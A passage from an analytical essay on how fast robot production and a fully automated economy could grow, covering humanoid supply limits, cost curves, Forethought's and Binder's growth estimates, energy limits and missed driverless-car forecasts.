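Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable, though for factories that didn't have to copy themselves. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as ball bearings, microelectronics and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. If closure is 96 per cent by weight, every 100-ton copy needs four tons of imports, and a thousand copies need 4,000 tons. Once the supply of vitamin parts stops growing, the number of factories that can be built each year stops growing too.

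Closure also depends on what counts as a part. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that copies itself just by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. Almost all the work has been done elsewhere. UBTECH's robots do more than that, but they too start with motors, gears, sensors, batteries and chips made by other companies. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that full closure would mean making all of these parts, as well as the tools that make them.

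### What a share of the labour is worth

Suppose 100 workers can make 100 robots a year. If robots take over half the work on each new robot, 50 workers are enough for the same output, and all 100 can make 200. If robots do a share *s* of the labour, and the workers can move freely to the tasks that remain, output can rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

before labour runs short. That is 2 times at 50 per cent, 20 times at 95 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent. As with the weak links in the economic models discussed earlier, most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. The formula also assumes that there are enough robots to do their share, and enough materials and machines for everyone to work with.

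The share has to cover the whole supply chain, from mining to final assembly. Nobody has published that figure for a humanoid, so suppose that final assembly takes a tenth of all the labour:

| Final assembly done by robots | Everything else done by robots | Share of all labour | Possible rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 5% | 1.05 times |
| 95% | None | 9.5% | 1.1 times |
| 95% | 50% | 54.5% | 2.2 times |
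| 95% | 95% | 95% | 20 times |

Running a robot assembly plant with almost no people could increase robot production by only 10 per cent, if workers were equally scarce at its suppliers and everyone could change jobs.

Closure is far lower in parts than in final assembly because parts involve many different industries. Assembly is mostly moving, positioning and fastening things, and a versatile robot can learn several of these jobs. A gear needs special steel, heat treatment and a grinding machine, and a chip needs a factory that costs billions. Many of the plants that make parts are already highly automated, so humanoids have less labour to replace there. But other companies build the machines in those plants, using parts from still more suppliers.

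The loop shows small signs of spreading to suppliers. MERICS reports that the American chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought UBTECH's Walker S2 robots for its plants, and that UBTECH uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. MERICS describes UBTECH's work with large technology companies as limited to pilots and concept tests so far, so any effect on chip supply must be tiny.

### How many robots the world makes

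The most detailed study of robot production is by Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI. They estimate output in 2025 and recent growth for five types:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3½ years |
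| Drones | 16 million | 2¾ years |

The average doubling time is about three years, but growth varied widely by type of robot. Arms, which do most of the robot work in factories, grew slowest. Humanoids grew fastest, but they started from a few hundred or thousand machines, which customers bought mainly for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière call this growth "probably anomalous" and trust the figure for four-legged robots more, which customers already use for inspection and security.

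China's official figures are more recent and show faster growth in industrial robot production. The country made 98,677 industrial robots in July 2026, up 30.2 per cent from a year earlier, and 635,056 from January to July, up 28.5 per cent (Kanchwala, 2026, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*). At 28.5 per cent a year, production doubles in about two years and nine months. The seven-month total is already higher than Epoch's estimate of robot arms for the whole world in 2025, so the Chinese statisticians must be using a broader definition, and the two sets of numbers shouldn't be combined.

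### From today's output to 2030

Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand exploded at the end of 2027. They first look at earlier surges in demand:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
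| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for robots. They expect humanoid production to reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and to be doubling every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Multiplying that annual growth by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold growth a year. After three years at that pace, production would be roughly 10 to 30 million a year.

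The range leaves out both extremes in the table. The drones' speed-up of 1.2 would give a result of only about 5 million. None of the products is a close match for humanoids. Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, but a robot that could replace most manual workers might attract more money than any wartime programme.

The second method is based on what factories need, and gives lower numbers. A new plant takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. UBTECH's experience roughly fits the Chinese figure. In a post quoted by NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the company claims that it went from 1,000 to 10,000 units in under nine months.

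Floor space and workers should not be serious obstacles. Denain and Rivière assume that a factory can make about one humanoid per square metre per year, and Liuzhou's planned rate is 0.7. At those rates, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 10 to 14 million square metres. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 people could staff the factories. This seems low. RoboFab, the American factory they use as a guide, is planned to have 500 staff in 6,500 square metres, and at that density the factories would need nearly 800,000 people, which is still a small fraction of China's factory workforce.

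This weakens the case that robots on assembly lines will soon speed up robot production. The robots would save wages, but the industry would run out of other inputs before it ran out of assembly workers.

### The gears in the joints

The precision reducer, a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint, is the robot part closest to a shortage. Motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer lowers the speed and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy arm. A humanoid robot typically contains 20 to 40 reducers.

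Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly production of each part by the number that one robot needs:

| Part | World production | Per humanoid | Most humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Torque sensors and precise position sensors are the next scarcest parts after reducers, with enough of each for 1.25 million humanoids. There are enough servo motors for about 4.5 million, and cameras and batteries are plentiful.

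The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times 2025 output, so it isn't holding production back yet. The limit is generous because it assumes that no reducers go to other products and that the robots have simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 motorised joints per hand, and if most companies chose similar hands, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers.

Reducer makers can expand, though. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms and nanometre precision of chip factories, and Chinese companies are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids. If demand surged, they think output could plausibly increase 10-fold to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million.

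The estimates for the end of 2030 combine the two limits. Factories and reducer plants would take most of 2028 to build, leaving about two years of fast growth. In these estimates, a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck, especially with reducers. The estimates describe what the industry could do if demand exploded, which would require much better control software than robots have today. The 10-fold to 30-fold increase in reducers is also a judgement, not based on any earlier case of such growth in that industry.

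Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gets a far higher estimate by comparing the weights of cars and robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms. If car factories switched to making 80-kilogram robots and produced half as much by weight, they could make almost a billion robots a year, which Todd thinks might take less than five years. But a billion humanoids would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current production, and car factories can't make them without new machines. Todd warns that a particular part might become the bottleneck, but Epoch's estimate is more convincing because it takes the parts into account.

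Neither calculation includes much help from robots, though Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. Denain and Rivière expect robots to shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production. Based on their figures, robots would help most by building factories and making reducers.

### What a humanoid costs

Todd starts from a price of about $100,000 and production of perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year. He then applies the experience curve with a 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling, as for solar panels. A 1,000-fold increase in production is about ten doublings, so the cost becomes

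$100,000 × 0.8^10 = $10,700

or about the cost of making a car. Strictly, the curve depends on cumulative production, but if production grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total grows just as fast.

The assumed rate matters enormously over ten doublings. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 per cent:

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
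| 5% | $60,000 |
| 10% | $35,000 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 40% | $600 |

Epoch considers production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable. With a 20 per cent fall, each of them would cost about $16,000 to $20,000.

Todd suggests that the cost of a humanoid could eventually drop to $2,000. He gets $1,000 from the fact that a humanoid contains only about a tenth as much material as a car, then doubles it because parts for fine movement are hard to make. That allowance looks too small, because even if everything else in the robot were free, $2,000 would leave about $90 for each of the 22 reducers in Epoch's simple design.

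UBTECH's results allow a first test of whether prices fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of sales. Its 921 full-size humanoids brought in 590 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or about 640,000 yuan (roughly $90,000) each. The growth rates it reported imply a price of about 850,000 yuan a year earlier, so the price fell by a quarter while sales doubled more than four times. At the 20 per cent rate, the price would have fallen by more than 60 per cent, to around 320,000 yuan.

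This is weak evidence against Todd's rate. UBTECH sold only about 45 full-size robots in the earlier period, so a few unusual contracts could have distorted the average. The mix of models may also have changed, and a company with rising orders has little reason to pass on all its savings. But it shows that industrial humanoids still cost close to Todd's starting price in 2026. UBTECH is trying to get its cost below $20,000 per robot, according to Fox News.

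Much cheaper robots exist for less demanding uses. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree introduced a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall at $5,900, but it isn't built for factory work. Chinese makers of four-legged robots have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 per cent, with basic models at about $1,600. Simpler designs and competition can lower prices faster than an experience curve for a single product would suggest.

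For a factory owner, a robot's cost per hour of useful work matters more than its purchase price. Todd assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years and that maintenance costs as much as the robot itself. A $10,000 robot would then cost less than 80 cents an hour, plus about 3 cents for electricity. Running the AI might add $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects this cost to become negligible within six years as software improves.

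By the same calculation, a robot at UBTECH's average price of $90,000 costs almost $7 an hour, not counting electricity and AI. If it works half as fast as a person, replacing one hour of human work costs about $14. If it also runs only ten hours a day, as Figure's robot did at BMW, the cost rises to about $33.

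## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

UBTECH's robots still depend on people for most of the work around them. Two recent calculations instead assume full automation, in which machines can do every production task, including making and repairing machines. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines, factories and power stations could produce more of themselves.

### The stages of an industrial explosion

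Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use "industrial explosion" to mean accelerating growth in physical production, driven by automated factories that build more and better factories. They describe their paper, *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), as a rough research note.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this explosion to begin after AI has taken over most intellectual work, and to be slower than the growth of AI, partly because hardware has longer lags. Robot technology also seems to improve more slowly. They guess that robots double in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so in a year or less.

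In the first stage, AI directs human workers. The workers carry phones or cameras so that AI can watch what they do, correct mistakes and coordinate large projects. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, until a group of factories can make every machine it contains. No single robot has to copy itself. In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building. Small things, such as bacteria, can multiply faster than large ones.

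Forethought estimates that the first stage would produce a gain of about tenfold, a figure it gets by multiplying three guesses and rounding. It guesses that better instruction would make the average worker about twice as productive, that better organisation would make the average firm about three times as productive, and that people who lose office jobs to AI would double the number of manual workers.

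Multiplying the three factors together probably overstates the gain. The first two overlap, because the best workers tend to work at the best firms. Workers also need machines and materials. Suppose better organisation triples what a factory gets out of both its workers and its machines, but the other two gains, fourfold together, apply only to labour. If labour has half the weight in production and σ is 0.5, the weak-links formula turns the fourfold labour gain into a 1.6-fold output gain, so the total gain is 4.8-fold.

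### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in about six years. To estimate how fast robots could multiply in the second stage, Forethought assumes today's physical technology and unlimited AI to direct it.

The first route compares what factories produce with what they are worth. A factory worth $1 billion that turns out $1 billion of machinery a year needs one year to produce its own value. For American manufacturing in 2022, the note gives $2.6 billion of value added (sales minus purchased inputs) and $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures must be trillions. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), all private equipment and buildings in the United States come to about $27 trillion, and the country's factories can't be worth a five-thousandth of that. The slip doesn't change the result, because only the ratio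 matters:

5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

The note's summary table also inverts both doubling-time formulas, dividing value added by capital, but the text uses the correct versions.

The factories would take two years to double the capital stock if none of the new machinery were used in the meantime. If it is used immediately, capital grows at 2.6/5.4, or 48 per cent a year. Assuming wear takes away 8 per cent a year, net growth is 40 per cent and capital doubles in 1.7 years. Davidson and Hadshar expect superhuman AI to make the same factories two to four times as productive, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

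The second way to estimate growth is to ask how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that matched the best workers and worked day and night could do the work of six people, worth about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, since the owner expects to use the factory for ten years or so. If robots double every year, the factories have to double too, and one year's robots have to pay for them. Suppose a share *f* of the robot's price is for the factory. At a doubling time of T years, that part of the cost rises by a factor of 10/T, so in thousands of dollars the robot has to earn

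240 · T = 100 · (1 − f) + 100 · f · 10/T

The doubling time is 1.1 years if f = 0.2, about 1.5 years if f = 0.5, and two years if f = 1. Forethought uses a looser version of this argument and also gets a range of one to two years. It then halves that estimate, assuming that half of a robot's cost is the pay of engineers and other staff whom AI would replace.

This route values a robot's work at today's wages, but wages would fall as robots multiplied. Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight than the first route. They put the doubling time at "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

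### Acceleration from cheaper robots

If the doubling time stayed at one year, growth would be exponential. Forethought expects the doubling time to shrink because robots, and the machines that make them, should get cheaper. When they cost half as much, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

How soon that happens depends on the experience curve. Published estimates for chemicals and energy range from one to ten doublings of production for each halving of cost. The American economy as a whole needs about three, and computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar take one to five as the range for robots. If the first doubling takes a year, this gives:

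| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Length of the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 3 | 9½ months | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 10½ months | 5.8 years |
| Cost never falls | 12 months | 10 years |

Early prices of UBTECH's humanoid robots fell by a quarter while sales doubled more than four times. At that rate, sales would have to double about ten times for the price to halve. That is outside the range, though it is based on only one company's first year of real sales. A bigger problem is that robots are only part of what has to double. If robots became cheap but power stations did not, power stations would limit how fast the economy could grow.

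Forethought bases its upper limit on how fast animals reproduce. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so machines with some ability to sense and act might double as quickly. Forethought also extrapolates the experience curve from the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots built by 2025 to 100 trillion, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. At that point, the doubling time ranges from a few days to less than a second, depending on the curve. Robots can't be built in a second, so we can learn little about real limits by extrapolating this far.

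### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

Comparing a factory's output with its value leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that the factory depends on. Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist and works at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, includes them by using input-output tables. Government statisticians compile these tables to record how much each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel goes into cars and how much electricity goes into steel.

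A made-up economy with two industries is enough to explain the method. One industry makes machines and the other makes material:

| To make one unit a year | Machines in place | Material used up |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 0.4 |
| Material | 2 | 0.2 |

Every year 8 per cent of all machines wear out. Nobody consumes anything, so all output goes back into production.

Suppose an economy has 100 machines, of which 50 make new machines and 50 make material. The first 50 produce 50 machines a year and use 20 units of material. The other 50 produce 25 units of material a year, of which 5 are used to make material and 20 go to the machine makers. Eight machines wear out each year, so the stock grows by 42, or 42 per cent a year. New machines start work as soon as they are finished, so growth is continuous and the doubling time is 0.69/0.42, or about 1.65 years.

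No other steady division of the machines gives faster growth. If 60 of them made machines, they would need 24 units of material, but the other 40 would produce a surplus of only 16. If fewer than 50 made machines, material would pile up unused. The 42 per cent is therefore this economy's von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, which is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all surplus output.

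Growth in a fully automated economy depends heavily on how many hours its machines run. If every machine ran for twice as many hours, each industry would need half as many machines for the same output, and growth would rise from 42 to 92 per cent a year. The number of extra machines needed to replace workers matters less. If replacing them required 10 per cent more machines for every unit of output, growth would fall from 42 to 37 per cent a year.

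With hundreds of industries, the same balance is

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

where x lists the output of each industry, and A, D and B are tables of numbers. A holds the inputs that each industry uses up, D the equipment it has to replace, and B the equipment it needs in place. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which the equation holds with positive outputs.

### The American economy without workers

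Binder solves this equation for 398 American industries using 2017 data, and adds two more, robots and data centres, to replace all the workers.

A humanoid robot that works almost every hour of the year, at $30 an hour, does about $260,000 worth of work. Binder assumes a production cost of $30,000, so the robot pays for itself in about six weeks. At UBTECH's average price of $90,000 and half the speed of a person, it would take eight months. For AI, Binder uses a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does. On that estimate, an eight-chip server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers. He says the server would pay for itself in about a week, but at the $70,000 a year he assumes for a worker, his figures give two and a half weeks.

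Such short payback times don't mean that the economy could double in weeks. A robot needs a factory to work in, and most of the capital in a fast-growing economy would be buildings and ordinary machines. That is why replacing the workers makes little difference to Binder's growth rates:

| How much factories run | Free labour | With robots and compute | Robots and compute ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
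| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At a growth rate of 0.56 a year, the economy doubles in about 15 months, and at 0.79 it doubles in ten and a half months. Even with today's factory hours and tenfold costs, it doubles in just over two years. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with less detailed data. He excluded Britain and Ireland because of flaws in their statistics, and the remaining growth rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

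No journal has reviewed these calculations. Binder thanks Claude for help with all aspects of the work and says that the appendices, which contain much of the method, "were written with heavy AI assistance" and are less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he lowered the growth rates somewhat after making his assumptions about robots and compute more realistic. But the basic method is old and well understood, and the main result is close to what Forethought got from a single ratio. The two results aren't fully independent, since Davidson commented on Binder's draft.

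In an economy growing this fast, construction would make up almost 20 per cent of output, compared with 5 per cent today, and machinery 17 per cent, compared with 1.

### Delays, mines and power

Binder then adds the things that slow growth down, one after another. With factories running round the clock, the results are:

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
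| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and compute | 0.79 | 10½ months |
| Twice the capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder models lags much as the simple lag equation does, but with separate values for buildings and equipment. The figures above assume six months for buildings and one month for everything else. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and materials sit unused for only about half the construction time on average, because builders buy them throughout construction. But most factories today take one to two years to build. Raising only the building lag to two years would reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

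Binder expects that mining poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, counting the metals together. As miners use up the best ores, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. He estimates that an economy five times as large would need twice the mining capital per tonne of copper, one of the scarcer metals. But iron, which makes up most of the metal in machines and buildings, is plentiful. So is aluminium, which can replace copper in many cables and motors.

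Energy is a much bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran entirely on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, could grow at 0.45 a year before lags. With nuclear power instead, the rate would be 0.50. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, which assumes that Binder's doubling of mining capital covers the switch to renewable power. If the solar figure is right, the same lags would cut growth to about 0.40 and raise the doubling time to 21 months. Binder accepts that four hours of storage isn't enough to get through a night, so growth on solar power could be even slower.

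The last row of the table depends on people's choices. People will want to consume some of the output, and a standard economic model of how much they save gives

g = (g* − ρ) / η

Here g* is the growth rate with everything reinvested, ρ (rho) describes how much less people value the future than the present, and η (eta) describes how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, a maximum growth rate of 0.59 falls to 0.33, close to Binder's result. Economists who use such models most often set η to 1, which would allow faster growth. Competition could also raise saving. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, but only the first does so and the second reinvests half, the first is more than twice as large after two years.

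### The first doubling is the slowest

These growth rates depend on a mix of industries that no existing economy has. The United States makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines, so it would have to expand its machine-producing industries before it could grow at these rates.

The simplest way to estimate the delay is to imagine that investors put a share *s* of today's national income into a separate, fully automated economy each year, and that this economy reinvests everything and grows at the rate *g*. If it takes *v* dollars of capital to produce one dollar of income a year, the automated economy will have caught up with the old one after

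t = (1/g) · ln(1 + g·v/s)

years. With g = 0.6 and v = 3, investing 13 per cent of income takes four and a half years, and investing 0.1 per cent takes twelve and a half. Putting in 130 times as much money gets there less than three times as fast, because most of the growth comes from the automated economy's own output. So a few determined investors, or one government, could start the process without the rest of society saving more.

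Binder also works out the transition for 71 industries, using a computer to choose the best investments while keeping consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months, because America makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, because they're already large and each dollar of their output requires a lot of capital. Since everything needs energy, Binder treats utilities' output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

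With realistic lags and saving, energy output doubles in about four to five years. For example, if lags average half a year and half of all output is invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Tearing down houses and offices for their materials would save a few months at most, because most of them are still in use and few would make good factories.

This is probably the most useful of Binder's results for judging what people would notice after full automation. For the first two or three years, the statistics could look fairly ordinary apart from a boom in construction and machinery. But the result assumes that the robots already work and that investors know what to build from the first day. In earlier technological revolutions, factories took decades to reorganise, and a market of many companies would make mistakes that a computer solving for the best path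 doesn't.

### Factories designed for growth

Up to this point, each industry makes things exactly as it does today, with robots in place of people. Owners would have good reasons to change that. Binder looks at several changes that don't need any new technology:

- An automated firm doesn't need offices, payroll departments or seats in its trucks.
- AI could run the average plant more like the best ones. American plants at the 90th percentile get about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than average, but Binder thinks that AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. That is much less than the threefold gain from better organisation that Forethought assumes.
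- Machines could be cheaper and wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billion-fold over a machine's 30-year life, so a machine's last decades are worth almost nothing compared with having more machines now.
- Robots and compute would cost only about 8 per cent of a present-day wage, so factories could use more labour and less equipment.

Removing offices and other things that only people need raises growth to about 0.88 a year if AI also cuts building delays to the fastest times builders have achieved so far. All four changes together raise it to between 1.28 and 1.41. Binder is most confident about the first change and much less confident about the others.

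He also finds that the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's if its labour had been free. Since then, companies have spent heavily on labour-saving machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital used per dollar of output. When labour is nearly free, a steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment is a better investment than one with five workers and a lot of equipment. Choosing the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and adding most of the other changes, gives a growth rate of 1.7 to 1.8.

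Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling times of four to eight months. I trust the lower end more. The historical comparison covers fewer than a hundred products and, for many of them, relies on inflation-adjusted prices, which can't fully account for modern machines doing more than older ones. Binder also assumes that all the time now spent on permits and other regulation disappears, and short delays matter more at these growth rates than at 0.56 a year.

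### Physical limits

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows for decades of engineering improvements and looks for a physical limit on growth. He focuses on energy because making anything takes energy, including power stations. If a solar panel takes ten days to produce the energy that went into making it, an economy running on such panels can't grow by more than 10% per day.

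Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designs a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, rolls out on the ground and is held down with steel staples. He adds cables, power converters and batteries that store energy by turning rust into iron. A complete system that sends power 1,000 kilometres would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it.

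The factories that make the panels need energy too, and in a fast-growing economy they have less time to earn it back. The growth rate g then follows from

C·g² + T·g = 1

where T is the payback time without the factories, and C measures how much energy it takes to build them. For the 1,000-kilometre system, T is 10.4 days and C is 154 days squared. That gives growth of 5.4 per cent a day and a doubling time of 13 days, or 16 with manufacturing delays. Across four designs, with up to twelve days of waiting at each step of the supply chain, Binder gets doubling times of between about ten days and a month.

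This limit applies only to energy production. The whole economy would grow more slowly if anything else took longer to double, and Binder names vehicles, robots and chips as likely candidates because they need long supply chains and very precise manufacturing. The design is also untested. It depends on a type of solar cell that companies don't yet make on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Claude helped with the design and estimated the energy needed to build the factories.

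Growth this fast couldn't last long. Covering all land with these panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from the roughly 18 terawatts the world uses now. At ten days to a month per doubling, that would take three to eight months. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the solar cells need, would run out after two or three doublings, though seawater contains far more iodine and other designs could do without caesium.

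An all-solar economy with current technology would grow at a rate of 0.48 a year, even without offices and other things that only people need. Its power stations would take more than a year and a half to generate as much energy as it took to build them, which is longer than any other industry's equipment would take to replace itself. Cheaper and lighter solar power could therefore speed up growth more than better robots could.

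### Whether chips would hold everything back

Chip factories take a long time to build, so chip production is the most obvious candidate for a bottleneck that doesn't show up in national statistics. In input-output tables, chips are a small part of a much larger electronics industry, so the industry's average growth rate could hide a chip shortage.

Binder replies that chips make up too small a share of the economy to matter much. In his fastest-growing economy, data centres account for about 0.5 per cent of output. If chips arrive three years after work starts on a new factory and the economy grows at 0.59 a year, investors would have to commit nearly six times as much capital, relative to the economy's size at the time, as they would if factories could be built instantly. That would still be only about 3 per cent of output. Binder acknowledges that he hasn't studied the semiconductor industry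 in detail.

His argument works for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. It is harder to say whether there would be enough chips at the start, which depends mostly on how much compute it takes to replace a worker. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026 would pay for about 390,000 of the servers in Binder's calculation, excluding their buildings. At 130 workers per server, those could replace about 50 million workers, so nine or ten months of such sales could replace everyone who works in the United States. But the estimate of the brain's computing power that Binder uses spans four orders of magnitude. If each worker took a hundred times as much compute as he assumes, replacing them all would take almost 80 years at the same rate of sales.

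Chips would be a serious bottleneck in the second case. More efficient AI could end the bottleneck sooner, and Binder expects efficiency to improve rapidly because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly. Some jobs would need only older, simpler chips, which many more factories can make.

### Remaining human tasks and missing customers

Binder's results mostly require automating mining, construction, manufacturing and power rather than every job in the economy, but even those industries may have tasks that only people can do. If people did 5 per cent of the work, the earlier formula for labour in robot production implies that output could still double more than four times before labour ran short. A few tasks that machines can't do would therefore limit how long explosive growth lasts more than how fast it starts.

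Tamay Besiroglu, who studies AI and economic growth, says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the Industrial Revolution involved simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance, as well as more horsepower. He expects economic growth to accelerate again, with AI as one of many changes involved. A calculation that changes only who does the work doesn't estimate how long the other changes would take.

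In the early years, most of the output would be machines bought by other factories, so growth wouldn't depend on people buying twice as many cars every year. Household consumption could grow too, because it would be a share of a growing total. In Binder's transition, energy output still doubles in less than six years when households consume 80 per cent of national income.

Limited demand could slow growth long before the economy reached a physical limit. Investors build factories because they expect people to buy the final product, and Fanuc's robot factories ran below capacity for lack of orders. An arms race or a project on the scale of settling space could provide almost unlimited demand, but those would be unusual circumstances. Without them, people might choose to take much of the gain as more free time and better services.

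### Regulation and the economists' forecasts

Governments could slow growth by requiring permits and inspections, but growth could still be fast if these only delayed new capital. Suppose every new machine and building had to wait seven years, which is how long the largest data centres in Virginia may have to wait for a grid connection. If 8 per cent of capital wore out each year, an economy that could otherwise grow at a rate of 0.79 a year would still double about every four years. To keep growth near today's level, governments would have to limit how much companies may build, or where.

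In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Fin Moorhouse, Binder argues that competition would make such restraint unstable, because countries that held back would soon have much smaller economies than those that didn't. This is plausible for rival great powers. But many countries have restricted nuclear power for decades, though this has done them some harm, and people who live next to a proposed mine or power line may care little about national growth rates.

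Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder cites Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast as an example and says such forecasts implicitly assume that full automation won't happen. This seems right. Acemoglu's forecast covers about ten years in which AI takes over only a small share of tasks, so it could be right even if Binder is right about what would follow full automation. The two disagree about what AI will be able to do, which input-output tables can't show. The forum post that carries Moorhouse's interview (2026) makes the similar criticism that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

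Binder also claims that, after full automation, no combination of scarce resources and construction lags could bring growth down to what most economists predict. To test this, suppose robots and compute cost ten times his central estimate, factories keep their present hours, and all power comes from solar panels with batteries. If solar power reduces his figure of 0.33 by the same proportion as it reduced the earlier one, the result is about 0.19 a year. If people reinvest only half of output, the economy grows about 9 per cent a year and doubles every seven to eight years. That is still several times the current American growth rate, so Binder's claim holds in this case, but it is well short of explosive growth, which usually means about ten times today's rate.

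## Forecasts that missed: driverless cars, solar panels and humanoid robots

Binder's growth rates apply once machines can do the work, but they don't show when that will be. Forecasting a date requires judging how soon a new machine will be reliable enough to use and how fast its production will then grow. Companies were far too optimistic about the reliability of driverless cars, while energy forecasters were far too pessimistic about the growth of solar panel production. Forecasts about humanoid robots have already been wrong in both directions.

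### Driverless cars

In October 2015 Google let Steve Mahan, who is blind, ride alone through Austin, Texas, in a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Over the next few years companies made confident predictions:

| Date | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Ford: cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing service by 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
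| September 2016 | Lyft's president: most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | People still drove almost all of them in 2021 |
| November 2017 | General Motors: a large robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Its company Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| March 2018 | Waymo, Google's former project: up to 20,000 Jaguars by 2022, enough for a million trips a day | About 2,500 cars of all kinds in November 2025 |
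| April 2019 | Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week and aimed to reach a million a week by the end of the year, which would still be a seventh of the volume it had planned for 2022.

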